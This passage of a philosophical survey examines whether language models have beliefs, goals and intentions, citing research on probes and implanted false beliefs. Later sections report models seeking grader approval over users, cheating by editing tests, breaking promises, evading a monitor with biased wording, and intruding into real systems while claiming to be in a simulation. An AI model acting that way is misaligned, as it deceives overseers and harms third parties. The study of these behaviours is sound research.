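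"Role play with large language models" uses the term "simulator" for the model together with the program that picks its tokens. It argues that the simulator has no beliefs of its own, not even simulated ones, and that only the characters it plays appear to have beliefs. For example, a model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may state that France are the champions. On the paper's account, the model is playing a knowledgeable person from the standpoint of 2018, although the answer looks like an honest mistake.

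Their paper was mainly about models that had not yet been trained on human ratings. If that training makes one character dominant, an observer can ascribe the character's beliefs to the chatbot itself and make the same predictions as someone who treats it as playing a role. Similarly, they conceded that once a chatbot can affect the world, for instance by sending email, it matters less whether it acts for itself or plays a character who does.

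Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, explained that he had been asking when the word "belief" is appropriate, not ruling out beliefs in language models on metaphysical grounds. He thinks the word's original use is for creatures that go and find things out, such as a person who walks over to a pot, looks inside and reports whether it is full of water. The word fits the bare network badly, because the network does nothing until a program runs it. It fits a chatbot better, and a system that can take in images, retrieve web pages, run code or control a robot better still. By this standard, McCarthy's thermostat has one advantage over a chatbot that only exchanges text, because the thermostat's state changes with the temperature of the room.

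Programmers can also give a model a memory. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss the inhabitants of a simulated town called Smallville, each controlled by a language model with a file of English sentences as its memory. The program adds the character's observations to the file, and the model selects the relevant ones and uses them to plan the day. One character, whose file included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that such an agent believes p when its file contains a sentence stating p. This is close to McCarthy's stored sentences, except that a language model, rather than logical rules, works out what follows from them. But the file does not contain all the agent's beliefs. If the agent knows that parties need guests, for example, that knowledge may be only in the model's weights.

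### Predicting decisions from a degree of belief

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) turned McCarthy's criterion of rational action into a test. An observer infers a model's degree of belief from some of its answers, then tries to predict its other answers. Brafman and Tennenholtz had similarly inferred an agent's beliefs from its actions, but Smolin and Wilder's method uses degrees of belief and allows for noise.

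They used three settings, each with 500 cases and an unknown fact that is either true or false. In the medical setting, the model reads a patient's profile, and the unknown fact is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and the unknown fact is whether a particular player is one. In the third, it reads the materials of a social science experiment and has to judge whether the average outcome was higher in condition A than in condition B.

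Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 16 prompts about each case. Three are questions about how likely the fact is, to be answered with a number, a rating on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or a choice among five ranges. The other 13 call for a decision. One is a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient. Four include a threshold, such as screening anyone whose probability of disease is at least 20 per cent. Four offer a bet, and four specify how much worse it is to miss a real case than to raise a false alarm.

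The bets, thresholds and costs are matched. A bet that wins r points if the patient has the disease, and loses one point otherwise, is worth taking if `r·p > 1 − p`, or equivalently `p > 1/(r + 1)`, where p is the probability of disease. Winnings of 2, 4, 9 and 19 points therefore correspond to thresholds of 33.3, 20, 10 and 5 per cent. A model that puts the probability at 25 per cent should accept every bet except the one that wins two points, and should follow the same pattern when the prompts mention thresholds or costs, so that one probability predicts all twelve decisions.

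Real answers are less tidy, so Smolin and Wilder assumed only that the probability of acting rises with the degree of belief, z:

`logit P(act) = α + β · logit(z)`, where β > 0 and `logit(q) = log(q / (1 − q))`

Each prompt has its own α and β. The model is equally likely to act or not when `logit(z) = −α/β`, so this value of z is its actual threshold for that prompt. A larger β makes the switch at the threshold sharper. The numerical answers fix the scale because their formula sets their average equal to z.

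They estimated these curves from some of the cases. For the rest, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers. They scored the predictions with a concordance index, which measures how often the predictions put two cases in the right order. The index is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95 in all three settings, while weaker models scored much lower. In the most capable models, z accounted for roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in answers.

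Smolin and Wilder estimated the curves from two ways of framing a decision and predicted the third. They also used two settings to predict another. For the most capable models, both kinds of prediction stayed accurate. These results support McCarthy's argument that statements about beliefs are more general than simulations. But a system could pass the test without having a mind much like ours. An ordinary statistical risk score with an adjustable cut-off would also make consistent decisions about kidney disease, though it could not make consistent decisions in Werewolf from instructions in English.

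Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each case two underlying numbers instead of one, and replacing the simple curves with more flexible ones. Neither change noticeably improved the predictions. McCarthy's criterion of economy therefore favours the simpler ascription, at least for isolated yes-or-no questions, the only kind they tested. They also checked whether the decisions contained information about the true answer that z lacked, as they might if a model screened sick patients more often than its apparent degree of belief warranted. In the most capable models, this effect was small.

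If an observer can ask a model only one question, asking for a probability works well. For the best models, Smolin and Wilder found that this number alone gave more than 90 per cent of the predictive performance they got from all the other answers together. It was less useful for predicting the weaker models, whose answers were also less consistent with one another.

Consistency also depended on the model. The strongest model switched close to the threshold that the instructions implied, however the prompt framed the choice. Weaker models often required a higher degree of belief before accepting a bet than before making an equivalent decision about thresholds or costs. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain this. They also argue that such models can still have degrees of belief, because their decisions vary with the same z even when they do not follow the stated numbers.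 McCarthy's criterion of consistency allows for this.

To study how beliefs change, Smolin and Wilder had two of the models reason about 30 cases in each setting. For each case, a model wrote five separate passages of reasoning, without being told to settle on a number, and gave five probabilities after each. About half of the variation in its probabilities for the same case came from which passage it had written. The probabilities it gave after one passage predicted its decisions after that passage better than its decisions after another, though they usually predicted those to some extent too. Some of a model's beliefs therefore come from its weights and others from the text it has just written.

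This is relevant to only half of McCarthy's criterion of reasonable change. The beliefs change in response to reasoning, but the five passages about a patient all start from the same profile, so an ideal reasoner would reach the same probability each time.

### Reading beliefs from activations

Herrmann and Levinstein doubted in 2024 that behaviour alone could reveal what a language model believes. Economists find out what people believe by offering them money for accurate forecasts, but a model cannot receive the money and may not care about it. Smolin and Wilder's results weaken this worry, since capable models respond sensibly even to imaginary bets. Researchers who have a model's weights can also read every activation, change any of them and see what happens to the output, which they cannot do with people.

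The usual tool is a probe, a small separate program that receives some of the model's activations, but not the text, and uses them to predict whether the sentence the model has just processed is true. The activations for each sentence define a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the points for true sentences lie mostly to one side of those for false sentences, a probe can find the direction that separates them.

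In McCarthy's terms, a probe is a first-order structural definition, a formula that reads beliefs from the state of one particular machine. Judging whether a probe is a good definition also requires something like his condition β. Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the beliefs that a probe reads to be mostly true on subjects where the model should know the answers, but it is not enough by itself. Azaria and Mitchell built probes that were highly accurate on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had detected some property that correlated with truth in the original sentences. Adding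 negations to a test is easy, but it is harder to tell whether a probe detects truth or a property such as "true and easy to check online".

Coherence requires a model's beliefs to obey logic and stay the same when somebody rephrases a sentence. Researchers can test this without knowing the truth. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a model should not assign high probability to both answers. Coherence alone is also too weak a requirement, because other sets of beliefs, such as those of most Westerners, may be about as coherent as the truth.

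Uniformity requires one method of reading beliefs to work across subjects, from cities to arithmetic. Some evidence suggests that language models don't meet this requirement. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities differed between affirmative and negative sentences.

Use requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces text. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If a researcher shifts its activations for "umbrellas keep people dry" towards falsehood, it should become more likely to recommend something else. Marks and Tegmark tried such interventions on models that were classifying statements as true or false. The test is generally difficult because a belief's effect depends on what else is going on in the model. For example, true beliefs help a model whether it aims to tell the truth or to deceive,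 but what it writes depends on which aim it has.

Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions partly match McCarthy's. Coherence covers his criteria that beliefs be consistent and include some of their obvious consequences, and use corresponds to rational action. Uniformity is a kind of economy, since one method has to work for all subjects. Accuracy has no counterpart, because McCarthy allowed a good predicate to ascribe false beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein also allow false beliefs, but they begin with true ones because these help explain why the model performs well. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, applied the four conditions to representations of emotion and found no direct equivalent of accuracy, since an emotion is not correct about the world in the way a belief is. Herrmann and Levinstein left open how a model's beliefs should change over time, which McCarthy's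 criterion of reasonable change addresses.

The larger disagreement is about whether to look inside the machine for beliefs. McCarthy's observer may write any predicate that makes sense of the machine, even if no single pattern inside it corresponds to belief. Herrmann and Levinstein think that ascribing beliefs would be much less helpful if researchers found no such pattern. Smolin and Wilder's predictions would be useful by McCarthy's standard whether or not researchers found one.

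### Implanted beliefs

Researchers usually have to guess which beliefs a model has. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, avoided this by trying to give models false beliefs and then testing how deep those beliefs were. One false claim was that cakes bake best at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They compared three ways of implanting such claims: instructing the model in a prompt, editing the weights associated with particular facts, and training the model further on documents that another model had written as if the claim were true. The training used 40,000 such documents, including imitation news articles and textbooks, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The main experiments implanted 24 claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download.

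Several of their tests correspond to McCarthy's criterion of obvious consequences. They asked the model to write software for a smart oven, to describe safety procedures in commercial bakeries, and to estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. A model that believes in the higher temperature should set the oven higher and expect more wear. Models instructed in a prompt and models trained on documents mostly used the false claim in these tasks. Editing usually produced only the claim or one of its consequences. Some consequences were remote. For example, training a model to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

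Slocum and his co-authors then tested whether the beliefs would survive challenges. They told the model that somebody had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the false claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Beliefs from documents mostly survived, except for the least plausible, but those from a prompt often did not. Some of the models even tried to persuade the opposing model. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length, more reasoning made little difference to the implanted beliefs.

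The researchers count this persistence as a sign of depth, but by McCarthy's criteria it is ambiguous. Beliefs should not change too rapidly, and 40,000 documents are a lot of evidence. But beliefs should also change in response to good reasons, and the opponent was right in this case.

The model with the false law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. If the model's state s includes the conversation, an observer can ascribe belief in the law in the first case and not in the second. This fits the model's answers, but the model learned nothing between the two cases that would justify a change of mind. It is hard to say that the weights alone contain either the belief that the law is true or the belief that it is false.

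Probes gave mixed results. A standard truth probe classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. It did so even for claims given in a prompt, which the model often abandoned under pressure, so the probe and the behavioural tests disagreed. For a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true and 20 false claims in a smaller model and trained new probes to tell true from false across many subjects. These probes identified most of the false claims but missed the most plausible ones implanted through documents, including all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about recent events before then.

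The model may still believe the false claims even when a probe can pick them out. The probe may have detected traces of words for surprise, which were more common in the artificial documents than in ordinary web pages. The experiments also concerned isolated facts. A person who came to believe in a different law of gravity would have to revise much of physics, and the researchers did not try to implant a connected system of beliefs on that scale.

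| McCarthy's criterion | Test on language models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious consequences | Set tasks that depend on an implanted claim without stating it | Training on documents usually carries over to the tasks, while editing usually does not |
| Reasonable change | Compare probabilities after different passages of reasoning; argue against implanted claims | Reasoning changes the probabilities, but most claims from documents survive correct objections |
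| Consistency | Present the same choice as a threshold, a bet or a cost | Nearly consistent in the strongest model, with clear framing effects in weaker ones |
| Rational action | Predict decisions from likelihood answers, and the reverse | Concordance of about 0.8 to 0.95 in the most capable models |
| Economy | Add a second underlying number for each case | No noticeable improvement |

### The dispute over whether models have beliefs

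In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a highly intelligent octopus that listens in on messages between two stranded people until it can impersonate one of them. It can keep up a plausible conversation but fails when a reply depends on connecting words with things it has never observed. They concluded that nobody can learn what language means from its form alone. Freire, Nahon and colleagues review this argument and later ones in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). Among the later ones, Goddu and colleagues argue that current language models don't have genuine beliefs because they produce language without a grounded grasp of truth.

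Freire and co-authors also warn against trusting the impression a chatbot makes. Language normally comes from people, so fluent language suggests a mind whether or not there is one. Users of ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, already credited it with understanding, and better performance might only strengthen the illusion. They add that the intentional stance is a way of predicting what a system will do and implies nothing about its nature. They also note that a probe can read information from a model that the model might not use.

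The warning about fluency applies to anyone who ascribes beliefs because a conversation went well. It applies less to Smolin and Wilder, who ignored how the answers sounded and asked whether the answers predicted one another. Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use addresses the point about probes. The remark about the intentional stance is harder to answer because it concerns what "belief" means. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. On Dennett's definition of a true believer, however, being predictable from the intentional stance is the same as having beliefs.

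In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues put the burden of proof on the sceptics. Someone who had exchanged letters with a pen-pal for years would conclude that the pen-pal had a mind, even if the two had never seen each other. Grzankowski and his co-authors argue that the same evidence should count for a machine unless there is a special reason to discount it.

They examine two such reasons. One is that models that pass some tests of an ability fail others they should pass if they really had it. They reply that a failure may have other causes. Some models miscounted the r's in "strawberry" because they received the word as a few tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters. People also make systematic mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although the ark was Noah's. Nobody concludes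 from this that they have no beliefs about the Bible. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that this objection has to be assessed model by model, because the weaker models failed to apply their beliefs in new settings and the most capable ones succeeded.

The other objection to ascribing beliefs to language models is that their training explains their behaviour without mental states, since they have only learned to predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses what the training rewarded with how a model achieves it. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for reproducing, but people still keep track of the truth about many things, partly because doing so helped their ancestors reproduce. Tracking the truth may likewise help a model predict text, though this doesn't show that any particular model tracks it. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that neither objection is decisive.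 They defend ascribing beliefs and desires, which they think require only modest abilities, but urge more caution about consciousness.

Theories differ in what they require for belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that agents like those in Smallville have beliefs on any plausible theory that defines belief by how a system tends to act or by how well one can interpret it as rational. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defines belief by tendencies to have conscious experiences as well as tendencies to act, so on his theory an agent that behaved in the right ways but had no conscious experiences would be a borderline case. Such an agent would have beliefs by McCarthy's criteria, which do not mention experience.

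Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, looked for behaviour that would be hard to explain without beliefs. They began with the view that a language model resembles a library or a photocopier, which passes on what people have written. A photocopy of "Shakespeare was born in 1564" refers to Shakespeare only because the author of the original did. They showed that this view can explain even new sentences. If a simple program replaced the name with another from its data, it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". Nobody had written this false sentence before, but it would take its meaning from the human sentences the program used.

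Names that a model invents are a harder case. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a new name for that person and state true facts about them. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had called him that before, so the model could not have copied the reference from its training data.

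A defender of the library view could say that other people supply the reference, such as those who rated the model's answers, its developers, the user or the reader. Lederman and Mahowald doubt that ratings are necessary, since they expect that models trained without them could do the same. The appeals to developers and users also face objections, because the developers might have built the same model for another purpose and a random process might have produced the prompt. Lederman and Mahowald find the appeal to readers most promising, but a reader could make equally good sense of a sentence drawn in sand by the wind, and most people would say that such a sentence means nothing.

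They suggest a simpler explanation, that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. This would also predict how it answers further questions about her. Citing McCarthy and Dennett, they argue that if a system has beliefs and intentions whenever these explain its behaviour well enough, such cases are evidence that language models have them. They think anyone who finds this theory of belief somewhat plausible should take the evidence seriously, though they do not claim to prove the theory.

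The game of twenty questions raises a doubt about the example. When the model first wrote "Marion Starlight", it may not have settled on anyone, and each new fact may only have narrowed the possibilities. A researcher could check by stopping the model after the name and having it continue from there many times. If the facts always fitted Robespierre, it would make sense to say that the model had him in mind from the start. If they sometimes fitted Danton or Marie Antoinette, the name did not yet refer to anyone when the model first used it.

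## Ascribing goals, intentions and deception to language models, 2022–2026

Smolin and Wilder could infer a model's degree of belief from its decisions because they stated the stakes in their prompts, such as how many points a bet would win. Outside an experiment, nobody tells the observer what a model is trying to achieve. If a coding assistant writes a program that passes every test, it may be trying to give the user a working program or to get a high score from the software that grades its answers.

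McCarthy held that observers may have to ascribe beliefs and goals together. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing any two helps to predict the third. Someone watching an animal can usually assume that it wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, and so can infer its beliefs from its actions. People do not agree on what language models want, if they want anything, so an observer often knows only what the model did.

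### Finding a goal by changing beliefs

One way to infer a model's goal is to supply its belief. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to study a side effect of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores the results, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers intended, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which the paper calls reward-seeking. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

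The obvious test is to state in the prompt that the grader and the user want different things, but capable models may recognise this as a test. In one transcript, a model tried to please the grader by siding with the users, reasoning that graders would reward that.

Højmark and colleagues therefore implanted the beliefs by training models on artificial documents, a method Slocum and colleagues had studied. They wrote about 4,600 documents for each party's preference, including style guides and meeting transcripts. The documents described what the grader, the users, OpenAI's leadership or European law preferred, but never how AI models behave, so a model could not simply imitate behaviour described in them. Most of the preferences concerned harmless points of programming style, such as whether to build a list with a loop or a comprehension, a more compact notation.

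They trained two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other learned the reverse. The measure is a difference between two rates:

`gap = R(grader: comprehensions, users: loops) − R(grader: loops, users: comprehensions)`

R is the share of programs in which the copy used comprehensions. The gap is positive when the model's behaviour favours the grader and negative when it favours the users. The researchers converted the rates to log-odds before averaging over different features and tasks, because a rate already close to 0 or 100 per cent cannot move much further towards that limit.

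An earlier version of the experiment changed only one party's preference, and it failed. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When they taught it that European law favours comprehensions, it inferred that the leadership must support the law and used comprehensions for the leadership's sake. It would have reacted in much the same way to a belief about the grader, so the change in its behaviour did not show whom it was serving.

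In this experiment, changing one belief also changed another, so the improved version sets both. McCarthy's test of deliberate action has the same difficulty, because it imagines changing only the machine's intention.

Unlike McCarthy's method, this one changes beliefs and infers the goal from the response, and it runs both cases instead of imagining one. It still relies on an assumption like his, that training on the documents changed nothing else that matters.

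To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, one to please each of the grader, the users and the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. The version trained to please the grader showed a gap of 81 percentage points in the grader's favour when the users wanted the opposite. But on the three other kinds of task, the version trained to please users seemed to lean slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that version, and note that the original model already favoured the grader. That is plausible, but it means a small gap is poor evidence about whom a model serves.

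They then applied the method to four stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. The average gap in favour of the grader across 14 sets of coding tasks grew during the run, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

Another experiment concerned honesty instead of programming style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise. The table gives the share of attempts in which it broke the promise.

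| What the documents taught | A model serving the grader would | A model serving the leadership would | Early stage | Late stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Break the promise | Keep it | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Keep the promise | Break it | 24% | 9% |

The late model's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader, whereas a model with a fixed habit of honesty or dishonesty would have behaved the same way in both rows. A second task, which involved falsifying reports, gave a similar result. The documents may also have done more than change the model's beliefs. At the early stage, both sets made the model break its promise less often than before. The researchers suspect this was because the documents drew attention to honesty.

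If a model had failed to absorb the documents, the gap would have shrunk towards zero, so this cannot explain the difference between 87 and 9 per cent, though it could explain part of the early model's small gap. The researchers examined whether later models were better at absorbing documents, and found that neither this nor the other alternatives they considered explained the trend.

As a further check, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned during training to cheat by editing the tests that scored their programs. On one feature of programming style, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

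The gap shows only which of two parties has more influence on the model. Something else, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might have more influence than either. The gap also does not show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its weights. If both ascriptions fit equally well, extending McCarthy's rule for single beliefs to goals would mean ascribing only the goal they share, pleasing the grader.

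### When a false answer is a lie

McCarthy's criterion of sincere assertion makes an exception for lying. An observer who applies the exception has to establish that the machine does not believe what it asserts and that it intends to mislead. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that both are hard to establish for current language models. They wanted examples for testing deception detectors, programs meant to reveal when a model is deceiving somebody. Such a test requires answers that researchers can confidently label as honest or deceptive.

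They worry about strategic deception, which is a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. Much misleading behaviour is simpler. A stick insect fools birds by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door without needing to go out may have learned only that whining gets it into the garden. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what he expects his opponent to think. One could test whether the dog is doing the same by seeing whether it changes its behaviour when its owner is clearly sceptical.

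The same question arises about a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications for a second copy, which made the decisions. The training rewarded decisions in favour of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model came to describe applicants from other countries in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have planned to conceal what it was doing, or it may only have learned a habit of wording. Smith and his co-authors think a habit is more likely, because the task was narrow, but they would want more experiments before labelling the summaries either way.

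Role play makes it harder to identify a model's intention. In a test of honesty called MASK, one prompt casts the model as an agent guarding a secret facility. After a breach, the president asks the agent whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that it was, but also described the agent snapping to attention and keeping his voice steady. The test's rules count the reply as dishonest, although the model may have been writing fiction, and writing a character's lie is not lying. Smith and colleagues asked several models about such prompts, and most found them much less plausible than prompts from real users. Gemini often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. The question may have raised the doubt, so these answers do not prove that the model had noticed the fiction while it was playing the part.

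In another case, a user told the model Gemma that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question would help him build a weapon, and asked for a single letter. Gemma gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt his plan. Someone who wanted him to believe the answer would not have told him this. Gemma may have been trying both to refuse and to follow the instruction to give a single letter.

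A prompt can also change the belief. When the researchers' instructions stated that Gemini was Qwen, a rival model, it called itself Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. When it was playing a character from MASK, telling it to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini. Instructions to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same lasting effect as the plain statement. Smith and colleagues conclude that the statement may have changed what the model believed about itself, in which case its claim to be Qwen was an honest mistake.

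Researchers therefore cannot establish a belief in one conversation and assume that the model still holds it in another. They can ask the model again, but if it is keeping up a lie, its answers will be unreliable in the conversation that matters. People often reveal a lie by acting against what they say, but a chatbot that only produces text takes no other actions. This is one reason some researchers expect to learn more from studying agents that use tools.

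They considered several other solutions. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a clearly stated intention to deceive is usually enough to identify deception. But researchers who relied on such statements alone would label a deceptive answer as honest whenever the model did not state its intention. Researchers could also implant a false belief, but they would still have to test whether the model had come to hold it. Højmark and colleagues face this problem too, but they need only a difference between two copies of a model, and do not have to classify any single answer as a lie.

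### Models that said they were in a simulation

In 2026, Anthropic had to decide what several versions of its model Claude had believed during cybersecurity tests. The models' task was to retrieve a piece of secret information from a fictional target. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and they entered real organisations' systems.

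Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) stated that Claude had believed the systems were part of the exercise. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure in the model's aims and conduct. Anthropic withdrew that judgment in a longer assessment in September, and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. It now said that the models' reasoning had been biased towards whatever conclusion let them continue, and that they had pursued the task recklessly.

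In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. Investigators showed the outputs it had received, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79 per cent of them to be likely signs of a real system, whereas during the incident the model had clearly described the evidence as real at only about 1 per cent of its steps. The model could therefore recognise such evidence, but something about the situation kept it from doing so.

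The investigators also edited the record of the incident and had the model continue from there. When they added signs that the system was real just before the point where the model committed to its plan, the share of continuations in which it said the system was real, or at least considered it possible, rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. The share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45 per cent. By McCarthy's counterfactual test, the action did not depend on the belief the model had stated. But when an added line stated outright that the machine was on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, although in 22 per cent of cases it looked for a simulated alternative.

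Two ascriptions fit these results. The model may have been so confident it was in a simulation that only an explicit statement could change that belief, despite any doubts it wrote down. Or it may have thought the system could well be real and accepted the risk. In the first case, the fault lies mainly in how the model formed beliefs, and in the second, in how much it cared about harm compared with finishing the task. An observer would need to know either the belief or the goal to choose between them.

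The model's answers to questions gave further reason not to take its stated belief at face value. Soon after committing to the plan, it acknowledged in up to 88 per cent of answers that real systems might be affected. Later the figure fell almost to zero, although by then the model had seen more evidence that the situation was real. It acknowledged possible harm in 27 per cent of answers when told that its operators would not read them, and in 13 per cent otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7 per cent.

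Anthropic concluded that at least one of the contradictory answers could not be an honest report. Smith and colleagues' argument suggests that each new question may instead have changed the belief. But a belief that disappears when the model is asked about its consequences fails McCarthy's criterion of reasonable change, so the model's reasoning could still be biased under this explanation. The explanation also doesn't easily account for why the answers depended on who would read them.

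The investigators also used a tool that translates a model's activations into English. At 44 of the 234 steps where the model's reasoning referred to a simulation, the translation indicated that the surroundings were real. The investigators gave this little weight because the tool's output can be made up. The model also had some reason to assume at first that it was in a simulation, since many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations and the assumption would usually have been right.

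Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no goal beyond the assigned task, and no sign that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading. Concealment would have suggested that the model expected its operators to object, and therefore that it did not believe it was merely doing the exercise. The model's reasoning nevertheless misled a monitoring program, which flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions when the reasoning was included and about half when it was removed. A false statement in a model's reasoning can therefore mislead a monitor even if the model did not intend it to.

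For another model, Claude Opus 4.7, the evidence supports ascribing a different belief, a false one that it had permission to access the system. Asked whether its target was a real company, it said yes in 89 per cent of answers, but in 75 per cent it also said that it had authorisation. Adding a record of the company's registration reduced the share of reruns in which it continued to engage with the system only from 69 to 67 per cent. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the share to 23 per cent, and in nearly all of those reruns the model only read data. A direct prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. The model had almost never questioned whether it had permission, and Anthropic called its conduct reckless because it had not checked.

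In July, Anthropic had also given some credit to an internal research model that stopped when it recognised a real company. In reruns from that point, the model stopped within ten further actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. It never stopped when investigators made the company look fictitious, and always did when they inserted a statement in its reasoning that the target was real. Recognising that the target was real therefore made the model more likely to stop, but the original transcript had shown an unusually good outcome. A small chance of stopping at each stage might still have added up to a large one over time, but Anthropic did not know whether the model would eventually have stopped. In another rerun, the instructions allowed the model to end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. Starting from the point where its intended target became unavailable, the model always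 ended the task within four turns. This is evidence that it had no separate goal of attacking anyone.

Later tests recreated the situation with simulated systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, this time correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The tests therefore cannot establish how either model would act if it wrongly believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic reported that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

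### Whether useful ascriptions show that a model is an agent

The investigators attributed the models' behavior to beliefs about reality and permission, and to a drive to finish the task. The philosopher Christian List argues that the success of such explanations can be evidence of real agency. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2025) proposes that a system has free will if it is an intentional agent that acts on its goals and beliefs, has alternative courses of action to choose from, and has intentional states that cause its actions, in the sense of making a difference to them.

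List takes the first condition from Dennett, but finds that Dennett's definition of a true believer makes agency depend too much on the observer. For List, success with the intentional stance is evidence of agency, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but agency does not consist in that success. Physicists believe in gravity because they need it to explain how things move. Similarly, if nobody can adequately explain a system without ascribing beliefs and goals to it, that is evidence that it has them.

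In his view, the second condition follows from the first because explaining what an agent does by its beliefs and goals already assumes that it had options and chose among them. This holds even if the underlying program is deterministic, because choice belongs to the whole system, described as an agent, and not to the physical computer. McCarthy had similarly used deterministic automata to distinguish what a machine can do from what it will do.

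List tests the third condition with two counterfactuals. Without the mental state, the agent would not have acted, and with the same state in similar circumstances, it would have acted again. Opus 4.7 comes fairly close to meeting both. It stopped when it had clear evidence that it lacked permission, and it engaged with the real system in about two-thirds of unaltered reruns. However, the investigators varied the evidence rather than the belief itself, so the belief remains an inferred part of their explanation.

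A critic can reply that the usefulness of a vocabulary shows only that observers find it convenient. McCarthy's view of belief as an ascription does not require List's further claim. List answers that describing a system's algorithm does not make a description of its goals false, just as describing neurons does not make it false that people vote for reasons. This is a good answer to someone who thinks that a system running an algorithm cannot have agency. It is less effective against the critic, who can accept both descriptions and still regard the description of goals as a convenient summary of the algorithm.

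List's answer to the critic works only if explanations in terms of beliefs and goals are indispensable, and nobody has shown that they are for language models. Researchers might still find a description of a model's internal workings that predicts its actions at least as well. List also argues that the demand for understandable AI gives engineers a reason to build systems with stable beliefs and goals, which may be true but is not evidence that existing systems have them.

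The incidents at Anthropic provide some support for each side. The claim that Mythos 5 "believed it was in a simulation" was a convenient explanation of what it did, but later tests undermined that explanation. Those tests were also about beliefs and goals, however, and they gave different results for different models. If ascribing a belief were only a manner of speaking, it is hard to see how the July report could have ascribed one incorrectly.

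## Introspection in language models, 2022–2026

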